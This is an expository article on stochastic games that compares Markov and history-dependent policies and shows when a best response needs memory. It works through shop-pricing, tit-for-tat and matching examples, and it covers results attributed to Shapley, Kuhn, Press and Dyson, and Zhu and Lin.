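# Markov and history-dependent policies in games: when a best response needs memory

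## States, histories and the kinds of policy

A Markov game, or stochastic game, models several decision-makers who act over a series of steps in a shared situation that their actions change. Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts that Shapley also proved that two players with opposed interests always have an equilibrium in which each player's rule for acting depends only on the current situation, and that Fink later extended the result to many players with any interests. Such rules, which ignore the past, have dominated the subject since. Much of the theory concerns when they are good enough and when a player does better with memory.

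Two shops in one town each set a high or low price every Monday for twelve weeks, after seeing whether the town is busy or quiet. The week's takings and the odds of a busy town the week after depend only on the two prices and how busy the town is now. In week ten, an owner who knew both prices could therefore work out the takings and those odds without knowing anything about earlier weeks. But the owner doesn't know the rival's current price, which may depend on the past. If the owner knows that the rival's price depends only on the date and whether the town is busy, past prices don't help predict it. If the rival copies the owner's price from the week before, the owner needs to remember that price. If the rival always charges a high price or always charges a low one, and the owner hasn't been told which, the rival's earlier prices reveal it.

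### The game

A Markov game has n players, a finite set of states and a horizon of H steps, after which the episode ends. At each step h, all players see the state s and simultaneously choose actions, which together form the joint action a. Player i receives a reward rᵢ(h, s, a), and the next state follows the distribution P(· | h, s, a). A player's opponents are all the other players, whether or not their interests conflict.

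"Markov" describes the environment, in which rewards and transitions depend only on the current step, state and joint action. It does not restrict how the players behave.

With one player, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. With one state, it is a repeated game, in which the players play the same one-shot game at every step. Only the players' memory can then link one step to the next. In some versions, play continues forever and the reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ below 1. This discounted version matters here mainly because the remaining game has the same form at every step.

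### Four classes of policy

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The classes differ in what the rule may use.

- A *stationary* policy uses the current state only.
- A *Markov* policy uses the current state and the step number.
- An *m-memory* policy uses these and the last m steps of play.
- A *history-dependent* policy may use everything its player has observed so far. Papers also call it "general" or "non-Markov".

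Each class contains the one above it. The step number is useful when the horizon is finite, since a shop owner may want to undercut the rival only in the last week. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, study discounted play and omit the step number, so their zero-memory policies are the stationary ones.

A three-week version of the shop game, with two states, two prices and H = 3, shows how fast the policy classes grow. A deterministic policy, one that never randomises, assigns a price to every situation it can distinguish, so k situations give 2ᵏ policies. The count depends on whether the owner sees the rival's price. The counts below leave takings aside.

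| Class | Owner sees states and own prices | Owner also sees the rival's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 2² = 4 | 2² = 4 |
| Markov | 2⁶ = 64 | 2⁶ = 64 |
| 1-memory | 2¹⁸ = 262,144 | 2³⁴ ≈ 17 billion |
| History-dependent | 2⁴² ≈ 4.4 trillion | 2¹⁴⁶ ≈ 9 × 10⁴³ |

There are 2 possible histories in week one, 8 in week two and 32 in week three, which add up to the 42 situations. Over ten weeks, a Markov policy needs 20 entries and a history-dependent policy needs 699,050, even if the owner never sees the rival's prices.

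The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* consider only stationary rules, on the grounds that the full sets of strategies are enormous and rather redundant. They are redundant because a policy that charges low in week one never reaches a history in which it charged high that week, so its entries for such histories are never used. Ignoring the unused entries reduces the count of 2¹⁴⁶ policies to 2⁴², and the count of 2⁴² to 2¹⁴, or 16,384. That is still far more than 64, and the remaining policies behave differently. Whether the difference can ever raise a policy's payoff depends on the opponents.

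### What a player sees

Authors differ on what a player observes, and so on what its history contains. In the textbook model, which Sorin describes in *Classification and Basic Tools*, the players observe the full joint action after every step. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, likewise let both players see the state and the other's action. In *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025), the history contains states and both players' actions but no rewards. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, by Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), each player observes only the states, its own actions and its own rewards.

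The last of these is less of a restriction than it sounds, because a player's rewards can reveal what the others did. An owner who knows the week's takings and their own price can often work out what the rival charged. Foster and colleagues use this in one of their proofs, building a game whose rewards encode the joint action in their low-order digits. These digits are too small to affect anyone's interests much, but players can read the others' actions from them. Still, players who see less have fewer history-dependent policies and can do less with memory. For example, an owner who doesn't notice a rival's price cut can't punish it.

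Two other kinds of information come up later. The first is the opponent's policy itself, as opposed to the actions it produces. Liu and colleagues treat separately the case where the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, and in some of their settings, whether the policy is revealed determines whether learning is feasible. The second is the state, which every player can see in all these models. A player that cannot see the state has to act on a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states, and even a lone player then faces a harder problem, a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

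### Coin tosses, hidden types and learning

Three sorts of variation in a player's behaviour are easy to run together.

A player may randomise afresh at each step. For example, the rival might toss a fair coin every Monday to choose between the high and the low price. This policy is stationary, and game theorists call rules that randomise separately at each step behavioural strategies.

A player may instead draw a whole policy before play and keep it for the episode. Suppose the rival tosses one coin before week one and then charges low throughout or high throughout. This probability distribution over policies is called a mixture. The policy drawn is the rival's type, which the owner does not see. In any given week, the chance of a low price is 1/2 under both the mixture and a weekly coin toss. But three low prices in a row have probability 1/2 under the mixture and 1/8 under the weekly toss.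 Under the mixture, the owner can be certain after one low price that the next will also be low, while under the weekly toss the first price does not help predict the next.

Kuhn's theorem of 1953 connects the two arrangements. In Sorin's version for stochastic games, a player with perfect recall, meaning that it remembers what it did and what it knew, can replace any mixture with a step-by-step rule that gives every course of play the same probability, whatever the others do. It can also replace any step-by-step rule with such a mixture. Foster and colleagues write out the conversion from a mixture to a rule. The probability of an action after a given history is the total weight of the policies in the mixture that would have made all the player's past choices and would now take this action, divided by the total weight of those that would have made the past choices. For the rival with the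 single coin, the chance of a low price in week one is 1/2. After a low price in week one, the chance of another is 1/2 divided by 1/2, which is 1. The equivalent rule is to toss a coin in week one and then repeat that week's price.

That rule depends on its own past, so it is not a Markov policy, even though it is a mixture of two stationary Markov policies. In general, a mixture of Markov policies behaves like a single history-dependent policy, and this causes most of the difficulties with Markov opponents.

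The theorem requires perfect recall. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) shows this with a one-player game that has four endings, where no step-by-step rule can give probabilities 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2. Suppose the player makes two choices in a row and forgets the first, and let p and q be the probabilities of choosing low at each. The endings low-low and high-high need pq = 1/2 and (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2, while low-high needs p(1 − q) = 0. The last condition holds only if p = 0 or q = 1, but p = 0 makes the first product zero and q = 1 makes the second zero. A player confined to Markov policies in a repeated game likewise cannot condition on its own past actions.

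Averaging the policies in the mixture at each state, using the original weights throughout, gives a Markov policy. For the rival, this is the weekly coin. Zhu and Lin prove that in a repeated game with stationary types, a player earns the same against the averaged policy as against the mixture. Their proof assumes that the player's own policy ignores history, and the equality fails without that condition. For example, an owner who profits from matching the rival's price can copy the rival's price from the previous week. This matches the rival's price every week after the first against the mixture, but only half the time against the weekly coin.

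Players can also learn across T episodes, each starting afresh, by changing policy in between. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026), each player picks a Markov policy at the start of every episode and receives feedback at the end, so all the adaptation happens between episodes. Zhu and Lin point out that a policy that adjusts during an episode is still one history-dependent strategy, chosen before the match and never swapped for another, even if it is natural to say that it "learns". Learning across episodes can be turned into a single mixture of policies by drawing one of the T episodes at random and replaying the policies used in it. This is how low regret (earning nearly as much as the best fixed policy would have) leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker relative of the Nash equilibrium.

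### Value, best response and equilibrium

Write π = (π₁, …, πₙ) for a policy for each player, and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone but player i. Player i's value is its expected total reward over the episode,

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = E[ Σₕ rᵢ(h, sₕ, aₕ) ], with h running from 1 to H,

where the expectation covers the random transitions and any randomness in the policies. Against a mixture, the value is the average of the values against each type, weighted by the type's probability.

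A best response is a policy πᵢ that maximises this value, given π₋ᵢ or a mixture of such policies. The maximum is over all history-dependent policies. Foster and colleagues note that a deterministic policy always attains it, so a best response never needs to randomise. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) takes the maximum over Markov policies only, whereas Liu and colleagues allow general ones. The choice makes no difference when the opponents' policies are Markov and known, but against a mixture, or an opponent with memory, the best Markov policy can be strictly worse than the best history-dependent one.

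A Nash equilibrium is a product policy, meaning that the players randomise independently, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others. Playing an equilibrium policy is different from exploiting a particular opponent. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy plays each action with probability one third and earns zero on average against any opponent. Liu and colleagues give the example of an opponent who plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second. A player who adapts to the opponent's play wins a constant share of all games.

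Every Markov policy is also a history-dependent one, so the best history-dependent policy does at least as well as the best Markov policy against the same opponents. *History Matters* (2026) states this too strongly, claiming that a policy which uses the history earns no less than a Markov one. A badly chosen policy with memory can earn less than a good one without it. The argument also holds the opponents fixed. If all players gain memory, the others will change their policies too, and the argument no longer shows who ends up better off.

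### Notation

The literature reuses a handful of letters for different things, m and K above all.

| Symbol | Meaning from here on | The same quantity elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of players | m in Foster and colleagues, Yorulmaz and colleagues and Chen and colleagues |
| H | steps in an episode | infinite, with a discount factor γ, in Zhu and Lin |
| T | number of episodes | K in Liu and colleagues |
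| m | memory length | K in Zhu and Lin |
| L | number of types in a mixture | L latent variables in Liu and colleagues |

Reward scales vary too. Liu and colleagues let the reward at each step range from 0 to 1, so an episode's total reward can reach H. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, cap the reward at each step at 1/H, so the total is at most 1. At H = 100, an error of 0.1 is therefore a thousandth of the maximum total in the first paper and a tenth of it in the second. Yorulmaz and colleagues minimise costs instead of maximising rewards.

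## The best response to a known opponent

Suppose a player knows the single Markov policy that each opponent will follow for the whole episode. The player can remember everything it sees, but some Markov policy earns it as much as the best history-dependent one. The proof turns the game into a one-player problem and then shows that memory doesn't help there.

### The opponents become part of the environment

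At step h in state s, the opponents choose the actions a₋ᵢ with probability π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h, s). Averaging over their choices gives player i an expected reward and a distribution over next states for each of its own actions:

r̄ᵢ(h, s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h, s) · rᵢ(h, s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

P̄(s′ | h, s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h, s) · P(s′ | h, s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

Both sums run over a₋ᵢ. The two formulas define a Markov decision process in which player i is the only one deciding anything.

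In one version of the twelve-week shop game, the rival sets its price by tossing a fair coin every Monday. In a busy week, the owner earns 10 if both shops charge high, 4 if only the owner charges high, 7 if only the owner charges low, and 5 if both charge low. A quiet week earns nothing. The chance that the town is busy next week is 0.9 after two low prices, 0.7 after one and 0.1 after none, whether or not it is busy now. Averaged over the rival's coin, a high price earns 7 in a busy week and gives a 0.4 chance of a busy town next week, while a low price earns 6 and gives a 0.8 chance. The owner can plan with these four numbers without considering the rival separately.

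The owner plans backwards from the last week. In week twelve the owner should charge high if the town is busy, so a busy town is then worth 7 and a quiet one nothing. In a busy week eleven, a low price is worth 6 + 0.8 × 7 = 11.6 and a high price 7 + 0.4 × 7 = 9.8. In a quiet week eleven the figures are 5.6 and 2.8. The low price is better in both cases, and by the same reasoning in every earlier week. The best response is therefore to charge low for eleven weeks and high in the twelfth, which depends on the date even though the rival's strategy does not. In the discounted game, which has no last week, Zhu and Lin show that a stationary response to stationary opponents is enough.

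The most the owner can still earn depends on the week and the state of the town, not on past prices, because the averaged rewards and transitions also depend only on the week and the state.

### Averaging over histories

A stronger statement is also true: every history-dependent policy, good or bad, has a Markov policy that earns exactly the same. To build it, look at all the histories τ that lead to state s at step h, and average what the original policy πᵢ would do after each of them:

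π̃ᵢ(a | h, s) = Σ Pr(τ | sₕ = s) · πᵢ(a | τ, s)

The probabilities Pr are those that arise when πᵢ plays against π₋ᵢ. The proof is by induction on h. The two policies are equally likely to be in any given state at step 1. Suppose the same is true at step h. By construction, they are then equally likely to choose any given action there. Because the opponents' choices depend only on h and s, the two policies have the same expected reward at step h and are equally likely to reach any given state at step h + 1. Their expected rewards are therefore equal at every step, and so are their values, which are the sums of those rewards.

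The average must weight each history by its probability given the current state. Suppose the owner tosses a coin to set the price in week one and afterwards copies the rival's price from the week before. Low prices bring people in, so the probability that the rival charged low in week one is 2/3 if the town is busy in week two and 1/4 if it is quiet. The averaged policy charges low in week two with those probabilities, and its expected takings that week are 3.8, the same as the original policy's. With unconditional weights, the owner would charge low half the time in either state, and expected takings would be 3.9. Zhu and Lin's formula weights each older history by its unconditional probability, but their proof needs the conditional one.

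The averaged policy does not preserve the way the copying owner's prices follow the rival's from week to week. This does not affect a total that adds up week by week. It would matter to an owner who goes bankrupt after two bad weeks in a row, but then the state should include last week's takings.

### What the proof assumes

The argument holds only if the opponents follow one fixed policy. If a rival's policy is instead drawn from a mixture, earlier prices are evidence of the rival's type, and averaging the policies would discard that evidence. The argument also fails if an opponent is learning. According to Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the common reinforcement learning practice of treating other agents as part of the environment is exact when the other agents' policies are fixed and fails when all agents are learning at once.

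The player must also see the state, as players do in every Markov game.

Finally, given the step and the state, the opponents' choices must be independent of the player's own coin tosses and of everything that happened before. Opponents may still coordinate among themselves, within limits. For example, two rivals can set their prices by tossing a shared coin every Monday, because the formulas use only the joint distribution of their prices. But if the rivals' prices follow a signal that the owner also sees, or if a coin tossed in week one still affects prices in week five, what the owner has seen helps predict the next price. Zhu and Lin assume outright that the agents are independent of each other.

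Under these conditions, a Markov best response exists whether or not the player knows the opponents' policies, but the player needs to know or learn them to find it.

### Opponents who remember

If the opponents use m-memory policies, their choices depend only on the current state s and the last m steps. Let w be the record of states and joint actions from those m steps, and call the pair (w, s) the enlarged state. After each step, w drops its oldest entry and adds the newest. The same averaging therefore produces a Markov decision process over enlarged states, so some deterministic policy that depends only on (w, s) is optimal, and this policy is itself an m-memory policy.

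This is Zhu and Lin's theorem for discounted games, and it extends earlier results for repeated games. When the opponents have memories of different lengths, the longest one determines the length of the response's memory. The enlarged state must contain the history that the opponent with the longest memory uses, which includes the history the others use. The player must also be able to observe this history, because part of the enlarged state is hidden if an opponent reacts to something the player cannot see.

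The growth in the number of enlarged states is a larger problem. In the shop game, the town has two states and there are four possible pairs of prices, so each remembered week multiplies the number of enlarged states by eight. One week of memory gives 16 of them, two weeks give 128, and ten weeks give about 2.1 billion.

Zhu and Lin illustrate an asymmetry that follows from the theorem, using one agent with a 2-memory policy and another with a 3-memory policy. If the 2-memory agent commits to its policy, the other can shorten its memory to two steps without loss. If the 3-memory agent commits instead, the other may gain by lengthening its memory to three.

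### Tit-for-tat as a two-state problem

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the most common payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores more in a single round whatever the other player does. Tit-for-tat is a policy for the repeated game that cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. It is a 1-memory policy that uses only the other player's move from the last round. For its opponent, the enlarged state therefore has two values, C when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and D when it is about to defect.

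| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| State C | 3, then state C | 5, then state D |
| State D | 0, then state C | 1, then state D |

With two states and two actions there are four deterministic rules. Play starts in C, so under the rule "cooperate in C, defect in D" it stays in C, just as it does under always cooperating. That leaves three rules to compare, with a discount factor γ.

| Plan | Total reward | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.8 |
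|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5 + γ/(1 − γ) | **5.25** | 6.50 | 9.00 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5/(1 − γ²) | 5.21 | **7.81** | 13.89 |
| Always cooperate | 3/(1 − γ) | 3.75 | 7.50 | **15.00** |

Alternating beats constant defection when 5 > (5 − 4γ)(1 + γ), which simplifies to γ > 1/4. Constant cooperation beats alternating when 3(1 + γ) > 5, or γ > 2/3. The best response is therefore to always defect when γ < 1/4, alternate when 1/4 < γ < 2/3, and always cooperate when γ > 2/3.

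Each threshold comes from one of the states. In state D, cooperating reduces the current payoff by 1 but makes tit-for-tat cooperate next round, when defecting will earn 5 instead of 1, so cooperating is better if 4γ > 1. In state C, defecting gains 2 now, but restoring cooperation means earning 0 instead of 3 next round, so defecting is better only if 2 > 3γ. Comparing only constant cooperation and constant defection would put the switch at γ = 1/2 and miss alternation, which earns 6.67 there, while the constant plans earn 6 each.

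The middle range depends on these particular payoffs. Write T, R, P and S for 5, 3, 1 and 0. The thresholds are then (P − S)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), and they coincide when T + S = R + P. This holds, for example, in a game where cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Against tit-for-tat, each act of cooperation brings b one round later, so cooperating is better whenever γb > c, in either state.

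In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) solve the equations for general payoffs and show that tit-for-tat is the best reply to itself after every possible last round only when the two thresholds coincide and γ equals their shared value. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting forever and average 2.5 a round with the payoffs above. A patient player does better to cooperate once after the defection and return to 3 a round.

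### A calendar in place of a memory

None of these responses to tit-for-tat needs memory, although tit-for-tat itself does. The two constant plans need neither a memory nor a count of the rounds. Alternation needs either a memory of one's last move or a count of the rounds. With a count, it is the policy "defect in odd rounds, cooperate in even ones", which is Markov but not stationary. A player with neither a memory nor a count can only cooperate with some fixed probability in every round. At γ = 0.6 the best such probability is 5/6, which gives a payoff of 7.54, compared with 7.81 for alternating.

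The same holds for any deterministic opponent, however long its memory, if the environment is also deterministic, as it is in a repeated game. Some best response is deterministic, and if the player follows it, nothing in the game is random. The player can therefore list in advance the action to take in each round, and such a list is a Markov policy.

This remains true when the opponent randomizes. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) studies opponents who react, possibly at random, only to the player's last n moves, and proves that some best response is deterministic and uses only the player's own last n moves. Because each move then depends only on the player's own earlier moves, the player ends up repeating a fixed sequence. The paper uses average payoffs over infinitely many rounds, but the result also holds with discounting, because the player's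 own last n moves are the whole enlarged state. The search for a best response is therefore finite, with 4 candidate rules for n = 1, 16 for n = 2 and 256 for n = 3.

Generous tit-for-tat, for instance, forgives some defections. With the payoffs above, its standard version cooperates after a defection with probability 1/3. Although the player cannot predict its moves, the best response is a fixed plan, which is to always defect if γ is below 1/2 and to alternate between cooperating and defecting if γ is above 1/2. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, has 2-memory, but a patient player's best response is to alternate, which earns an average of 4 a round. So a best response can need less memory than the theorem allows.

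Memory helps when the opponent's behaviour depends on a chance event that the player saw but that the current state does not record. Suppose the town is always busy, so the state carries no information about the rival's price, and the owner earns 1 only in weeks when the two prices match. The rival sets its first price by a coin toss and then, each week, keeps its previous price with probability 0.9. The owner knows this rule. Under any Markov policy, the owner matches the rival in 6 weeks out of 12 on average. Copying the rival's last price raises the average to 0.5 + 11 × 0.9 = 10.4 weeks. The chance event can also come from the environment. If the town is busy only in some weeks, a rival might follow a deterministic rule of charging low in the week after a busy one and high otherwise. The owner then has to remember whether last week was busy.

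### Why a longer memory gains nothing

Zhu and Lin's theorem is about the best response, but Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, prove a result about every response when two players repeat one game indefinitely. Suppose player X looks only at recent history and player Y remembers more. For any policy Y uses, there is a policy with X's memory length that would give each player exactly the same average score as Y's policy does. Press and Dyson remark that one might have expected an intricate strategy that uses X's last thousand moves to beat a player who remembers only the last round.

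The proof repeats the averaging argument, with the recent history in place of the state. Given the recent history, X's move is independent of anything older. We can therefore average Y's choice over the older histories, weighting each by how often it occurs with that recent history, without changing the joint distribution of the two players' moves. Scores depend only on that distribution, so they stay the same too. To X, Y's extra memory is just a source of randomness. In a second proof, Press and Dyson show that Y cannot avoid this result by switching policy from one move to the next, since the average of those policies has the same effect.

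They use the result mainly to show how far a 1-memory player can push an opponent. Suppose X cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after X alone cooperated, 7/26 after Y alone cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. However Y plays, X's average score then exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by three times as much as Y's does. The best Y can do, even with a longer memory, is cooperate every time, which gives Y about 1.91 and X about 3.73.

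The result means that Y gains nothing from a longer memory than X's, but a memory as long as X's can still help. Against the rival who keeps its price nine times out of ten, one week of memory nearly doubles the owner's earnings, and a second week adds nothing.

The result also concerns the policy Y ends up playing, not how Y finds it. Press and Dyson point out that to compute the equivalent short policy, Y has to play or simulate the game long enough to learn how often each older history occurs. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) raises the same difficulty, since Y does not know before the game begins which outcomes to average over. A long memory can therefore help Y find a response, even though the response itself does not use that memory.

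The scores in the theorem are long-run averages. In a short or discounted game, the mix of older histories behind a given recent one changes from round to round, so the equivalent short-memory policy must change too and needs to know the round number. The game must also stay the same throughout and have no hidden information. Press and Dyson contrast such a game with bridge, where a player who remembers every card has an advantage over one who remembers only the last trick, because the cards already played give information about those still in the other hands.

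X's policy must also stay fixed. If X revises it in response to Y's play, X's moves depend on more of the past than its official memory contains, and the averaging no longer applies. Press and Dyson say that the situation is less clear-cut when X changes its policy.

The theorem also covers only one pairing. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) notes that a long-memory policy may earn a different amount against itself than a short-memory one would, because neither player in that match has a short memory. In a population where successful policies spread, this difference can determine which policy spreads. A population also contains several kinds of opponents, and a player may not know which kind it has met. *The Art of War* reports Adami and Hintze's finding that policies like X's can be effective in a population if their users can identify each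 opponent and play accordingly.

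## The best response to a mixture of Markov policies

When an opponent plays a mixture of Markov policies, its earlier actions are evidence about which policy it drew. A Markov policy cannot use this evidence, so it can do worse than a history-dependent policy, as a very small game shows.

### Matching an opponent who never changes

Foster and colleagues describe a two-step game with one state and two players, who each choose action 1 or action 2 at each step. In step one, player 1 earns 1/2 if the opponent plays action 1 and nothing otherwise, whatever player 1 does. In step two, player 1 earns 1/2 if the two actions match. The opponent tosses a fair coin to choose its first action, then repeats that action in step two.

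A Markov policy plays action 1 in step two with some fixed probability q. The opponent is equally likely to play 1 or 2, so the actions match with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2. Every Markov policy therefore has an expected reward of 1/4 in each step and 1/2 in total. A first reward of 1/2 means the opponent played 1, and a first reward of zero means it played 2, so a player who remembers the first reward can always match in step two and has an expected total of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. No policy can do better, because the player cannot affect the first reward and this strategy always gets the full second reward.

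Foster and colleagues write the opponent as a single policy with memory. Like the rival who tosses one coin before week one, this opponent can also be described as a mixture of two equally likely memoryless types, one that always plays 1 and one that always plays 2. Any given policy of player 1 earns the same under either description.

The gap grows with the horizon. Suppose an episode has H steps, a match at any step gives a reward of 1/H, and each type repeats its action throughout. A Markov policy still matches half the time on average. A player with memory guesses at the first step and then copies the opponent's action. It misses only the first match, and only in half of all episodes, so its expected reward is 1 − 1/(2H).

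| Steps H | Best Markov policy | Best history-dependent policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.958 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.995 |

A player who knew the type in advance would earn 1. A player who doesn't know the type but can remember earlier play earns only 1/(2H) less, which is negligible in a long episode, while a player without memory loses half of the possible reward.

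### Why averaging over histories fails

A player facing one Markov policy faces a single Markov decision process. With a mixture, the player faces a different decision process for each policy in the mixture and doesn't know which one applies.

The averaging argument still works against each type separately. Copying earns the same as the Markov policy "guess, then always play 1" against the type that always plays 1, and the same as "guess, then always play 2" against the other type. But the player must choose its policy before it knows the type. Each of these Markov policies does very well against one type and very badly against the other, and averages 1/2.

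The proof fails against a mixture because the opponent's choice is independent of the past only when we condition on the type as well as the step and the state.

### Updating the weights on the types

Let the types be Markov policies ρ₁, …, ρ_L with probabilities p₁, …, p_L. If the player sees the opponent's actions b₁, b₂, and so on, Bayes' rule gives the weight on type l after a history τ that leads up to step h:

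wₗ(τ) ∝ pₗ · Π ρₗ(bₖ | k, sₖ), with k running from 1 to h − 1.

Dividing by the sum over all types makes the weights add up to 1. The formula leaves out the probabilities of the player's own actions and of the state transitions because they are the same for every type and cancel. The player chooses its actions without knowing the type, and the transitions depend only on the joint action.

In the matching game, one observation moves the weight on the true type from 1/2 to 1. Noisier types take longer to identify. Suppose one type plays action 1 with probability 0.9 at every step and the other plays it with probability 0.1. Each 1 the player sees multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 9, and each 2 divides them by 9. The weights therefore depend only on how many more 1s than 2s the opponent has played, and the best response is to play whichever action has been more common so far.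 This matches with probability 0.5 at step one, 0.82 after one observation, 0.878 after three and 0.893 after five. The probability approaches 0.9, while a Markov policy matches with probability 0.5 at every step.

Choosing the best action for the current step is enough here, because the player's action changes neither the next state nor what the player learns. This is true in any repeated game with Markov types whose actions the player can see. In a game with several states, the player's action also affects the next state.

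If the player doesn't see the opponent's actions, its own actions can also affect how much it learns. Suppose it sees only the states. Each type then gives a chance of moving to the next state, averaged over the actions it might have taken:

P̄ₗ(s′ | k, s, a) = Σ ρₗ(b | k, s) · P(s′ | k, s, (a, b)), summing over b,

wₗ(τ) ∝ pₗ · Π P̄ₗ(sₖ₊₁ | k, sₖ, aₖ).

If the player also sees its rewards, the sum at each step includes only the actions b that would have produced the reward it received.

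In the shop game, suppose the rival always charges low or always charges high, with equal chance, and the owner can't see its prices. The takings reveal the rival's price in a busy week, but they are always zero in a quiet week, when the only clue is whether the town is busy the week after.

| Owner's price in a quiet week | Town next week | Chance if rival is always low | Chance if rival is always high | New weight on "always low" |
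|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Busy | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7/8 |
| High | Quiet | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/4 |
| Low | Busy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 9/16 |
| Low | Quiet | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1/4 |

An owner who then guesses the likelier type is right 80% of the time after charging high and 60% of the time after charging low. But charging high lowers the chance of a busy town from 80% to 40%. Deciding how much reward to give up for information about the type is a planning problem over belief states.

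### A mixture is one policy with memory

The same weights turn the mixture into a single policy:

ρ̄(b | τ, s) = Σ wₗ(τ) · ρₗ(b | h, s), summing over the types.

We can check this by multiplying the probabilities that ρ̄ gives to the opponent's actions over a whole episode. The factor at step h is Σ pₗ Π ρₗ(bₖ | k, sₖ), with the products running up to step h, divided by the same sum with the products running up to step h − 1. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving Σ pₗ Π ρₗ(bₖ | k, sₖ) over the whole episode, which is the probability of those actions under the mixture. This is Kuhn's theorem for a mixture of Markov policies, and it allows the types themselves to randomise.

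The state-by-state average uses the same formula with the original weights pₗ in place of wₗ(τ).

No Markov policy is equivalent to the mixture. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, call two policies outcome-equivalent if they give every course of play the same probability against every opponent. They prove that this happens exactly when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities after every history that one of them can produce. Their proof is for games in which players take turns, but the argument also works when players move at once. Any policy equivalent to the matching opponent must therefore play 1 after a 1 and 2 after a 2, at the same step and in the same state, which a Markov policy can't do.

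Markov policies are therefore not closed under mixing, although history-dependent policies are. Drawing a Markov policy at random can produce behaviour that no single Markov policy reproduces. A mixture of Markov policies is equivalent to a Markov policy only if, at each step and state, ρ̄ gives the same action probabilities after every history that leads there.

Allowing a fixed amount of memory does not restore closure. Main and Randour stress that Kuhn's theorem relies on unlimited memory, and the noisy types show why. The opponent's next action has a different probability for every possible lead of 1s over 2s, and in endless play the lead can be any whole number. A machine with finitely many memory states that randomises only its actions can't produce infinitely many different probabilities. A machine that also randomises its starting state can reproduce the mixture with two memory states,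 by picking a type at the start and remembering it. Main and Randour prove more generally that randomising the starting state as well as the actions gives strictly more behaviours than randomising the actions alone.

Zhu and Lin state that the best response to a mixture of fixed-memory policies need not have fixed memory. Against the noisy types, a responder who remembers only the last m steps can't always tell which action the opponent has played more often. If the opponent has just played 2 for m steps in a row, the responder may be unable to tell whether 1 was far ahead before the run or only slightly ahead, and the best action may depend on this. In a long enough episode, every m-memory policy therefore does worse than the best response, but the loss can be small. A player who follows the majority of the last five actions matches with probability 0.893, and the upper limit is 0.9.

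### How well a Markov policy can do

Finding the best Markov policy against a mixture is harder than it looks. In a two-week shop game that starts in a busy week, suppose the rival either always charges low or always charges high. The state in week two is evidence of the rival's type, because a low-price rival makes a busy town more likely. The table gives the owner's expected takings against this mixture and against its state-by-state average, the rival who tosses a coin every week.

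| Owner's policy (week one; busy week two) | Against the weekly coin | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Low; high | **11.6** | 11.3 |
| Low; low | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| High; high | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| High; low | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Low; copy the rival's last price | 11.15 | **11.75** |

Against the weekly coin, high is the better price in a busy week two, whatever the owner charged in week one. Against the mixture, the better price in a busy week two is the opposite of what the owner charged in week one. If the town is busy after the owner charged high, the odds are 7 to 1 that the rival charges low, but if the owner charged low, they are only 9 to 7. An owner restricted to Markov policies therefore can't settle the price for week two before choosing the price for week one, and ordinary backward planning no longer finds the best Markov policy.

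Memory adds only 0.45 here, about 4%, because part of the information is already in the state. The most that memory can add depends on the number of types, L. Suppose rewards are never negative, and let Vₗ* be the most the player could earn if it knew that it faced type l. Some Markov policy earns Vₗ* against that type, so it earns at least pₗVₗ* against the mixture. No policy earns more than Σ pₗVₗ*. The largest of these L terms is at least 1/L of their sum, so the best Markov policy earns at least 1/L of what the best history-dependent policy earns.

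The factor 1/L cannot be improved in general. Suppose the matching game has L actions and H steps, and the opponent is equally likely to be any of L types, each repeating its own action. A Markov policy earns an average of 1/L per step, while a player who sees the opponent's actions earns 1 − (L − 1)/(LH). With 10 types and 100 steps, these are 0.1 and 0.991. A player who sees only its own rewards has to try actions one by one until it finds a match, and averages 0.955 over the whole game.

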